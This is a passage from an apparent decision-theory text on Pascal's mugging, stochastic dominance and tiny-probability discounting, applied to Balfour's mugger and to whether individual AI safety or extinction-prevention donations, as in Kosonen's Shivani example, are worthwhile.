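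A rule this permissive also allows a new kind of exploitation. It permits an agent with little background uncertainty to exchange a certain loss of $100 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1,000,000, and then to exchange that risk for a certain loss of $101. Together, the two exchanges cost the agent a dollar for certain. The agent can prevent this only by letting its earlier choices restrict its later ones, as on the permissive view discussed earlier. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, keeps that view but rules out the most thorough forms of recklessness and of its opposite.

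### Balfour's pint and the two shops

Balfour's mugger tests where this permission ends. He asked Pascal to buy him a £2 pint, which had a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion future lives. Suppose £2 given to a good health charity does about as much good as saving 1/1,500 of a life. If W is a billion lives, buying the pint dominates the donation only if its chance of success is at least about 7 × 10⁻¹³. The actual chance is 10⁻¹⁵, so Pascal may refuse. But if W is 10¹³ lives, the threshold falls to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷, and Pascal has to buy the pint.

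The rule protects an agent much better from large demands than from small ones, so a mugger can succeed by asking for less even when promising more wouldn't work. The protection also weakens as the agent becomes more unsure about the rest of the universe.

The mugger also made Pascal choose between two shops by how each route might affect human survival. Pascal answered with a story about how the shops' colours might sway future leaders, but it failed to show that the risks were equal. The mugger concluded that Pascal must spend his life looking for the action least likely to destroy humanity, and might even have to commit murder.

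Stochastic dominance gives Pascal a better answer because it doesn't require the risks to be equal. Suppose the safer route takes an hour longer. The mugger puts an average life at about 20,000 days, so an hour is about 1/480,000 of a life. If W is a billion lives, Pascal may choose the quicker route unless it raises the chance of extinction by more than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. He may also go to a restaurant, even though he could unknowingly be carrying a new disease that would kill everyone. He no longer has to reorganise his life around every imaginable difference in risk, although a larger W would again reduce his freedom.

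### The chance of a disaster and the chance of averting it

Some people dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging. Others commonly reply that an AI disaster is much too likely for that, but they confuse the probability of the disaster with the probability that one person's work will prevent it.

Suppose God will toss a fair coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he will make it land heads in return for your wallet. This is plainly a mugging, even though the probability of hell is one half, because the chance that handing over your wallet would change the result is minute.

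If an action lowers the probability of a disaster by d, and the disaster would cause a loss of L, an expected-value maximiser values the action at d × L, however likely the disaster was beforehand. State discounting doesn't depend on that initial probability either, since it gives the action no value whenever d is below the threshold.

Under other rules, the existing danger does matter, as it did for tail discounters and for agents with bounded utility. With r(p) = p², a risk-weighting agent treats a small reduction d in a disaster of probability q as if it were

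2 × (1 − q) × d

This is nearly 2d when the disaster is very unlikely, d when its probability is 50%, and 0.1d when its probability is 95%. Such an agent would therefore give up the most to remove a danger that is already very unlikely.

Whether AI safety work is a mugging therefore depends on how much difference one person can make. One argument that the difference isn't tiny is that the outcome is still open, a few people will have great influence over it, and almost anyone can reach a president or the head of an AI company through about four acquaintances. But such connections are weak evidence, because billions of other people have them too, and they can't all have a good chance of deciding what happens.

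A better way to estimate one person's effect is to divide the whole field's effect by the number of people in it. Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point. On average, each lowers it by one in a million, which is comparable to the chance that one vote decides a large national election. If the whole field lowered it by only a millionth of a percentage point, each person's share would be one in a trillion. Whether this work is a case of Pascal's mugging therefore depends mostly on how much the field can achieve.

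The estimate must also include the chance of doing harm. People who work on AI safety disagree about which projects help, and many think that some respected projects make a disaster more likely. If a career has a 3 in a million chance of preventing a disaster and a 2 in a million chance of causing one, it reduces the risk by one in a million. If the two chances are equal, the net benefit is zero, however large the stakes.

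People who point to the high probability of disaster may be talking about what governments should do. A government can change a great deal, so if the danger is high, a serious effort would probably lower it substantially. That is a good reason for a government to act, but it is a reason for an individual to act only if their contribution would make a difference.

### One person's effect or the group's

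Kosonen examines this problem through the example of Shivani, a donor with $10,000. She could save about 2.5 lives by giving it to a malaria charity, or she could use it to try to prevent human extinction. The table gives Kosonen's estimates of how much the money would lower the chance of extinction or an equally bad AI disaster. It also shows how large the expected number of future lives would have to be for preventing these disasters to be the better use of the money.

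| Cause | Reduction in risk | Future lives needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion |

The AI figure assumes that the chance of disaster in the next century is 0.1% and that a billion dollars would reduce that chance by a hundredth. Kosonen considers both assumptions conservative.

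Someone who ignores tiny probabilities could argue that Shivani should choose the malaria charity because she will almost certainly make no difference to human survival. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument. But if 100,000 donors reason this way, the world loses a billion dollars of AI safety work, which would have lowered the chance of disaster by 1 in 100,000. That reduction is too large to ignore, even for someone whose threshold is one in a million. The asteroid defence operators made the same mistake when they each held their fire.

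Kosonen concludes that discounters need a principle of collective difference-making, under which agents consider whether the group has a reasonable chance of success. The principle doesn't force them to pay muggers. If a googolplex of people each pay the same mugger, he is no more likely to have magic than if one person pays. Their payments don't add up as the donors' contributions do, so the group's chance of success is still tiny.

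It is harder to say why one person should act on what a group could achieve. Kosonen describes several possible reasons:

- Groups may have reasons to act, which give their members reasons to do their part.
- A person may help to cause a result even if it would have happened without them. The philosopher Julia Nefsky defends a view of this kind for cases where it is still uncertain whether enough people will contribute.
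- Rule-consequentialists follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and "help to prevent extinction" may be one of them.
- Under evidential decision theory, an agent considers what its choice indicates as well as what it causes. If Shivani's choice is good evidence of what similar donors will do, she should reason almost as if she were choosing for all of them.

A critic can reply that Shivani controls only her own $10,000. If her decision doesn't affect what the other donors do, she can't choose the group's chance of success.

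The principle also needs a rule for who belongs to the group. With a threshold of one in a million, a group of 100,000 donors has enough effect to count, but a group of 1,000 doesn't. If the group includes everyone who faces a similar choice, Shivani's decision may depend on how many inhabitants of distant galaxies are also threatened by asteroids, which she can't know. If it leaves them out, her planet and theirs could all be destroyed because everyone ignored their own small chance of stopping an asteroid. Kosonen doesn't settle these questions, but argues that discounting doesn't justify neglecting extinction, with or without the collective principle. With it, the group's effect is large enough to count. Without it, discounting leads to results like the unfired defences and is itself implausible.

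Expected-value maximisers avoid the difficulty because the value of the group's effort is the sum of the values of its members' contributions. Tarsney's rule avoids it too. Shivani compares 2.5 lives with a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing disaster, so giving to AI safety dominates only if W is above roughly 25 billion lives and the number of future lives at stake is much larger still. The 100,000 donors together compare 250,000 lives with a 1 in 100,000 chance, so their threshold for W is also roughly 25 billion lives (250,000 × 100,000).
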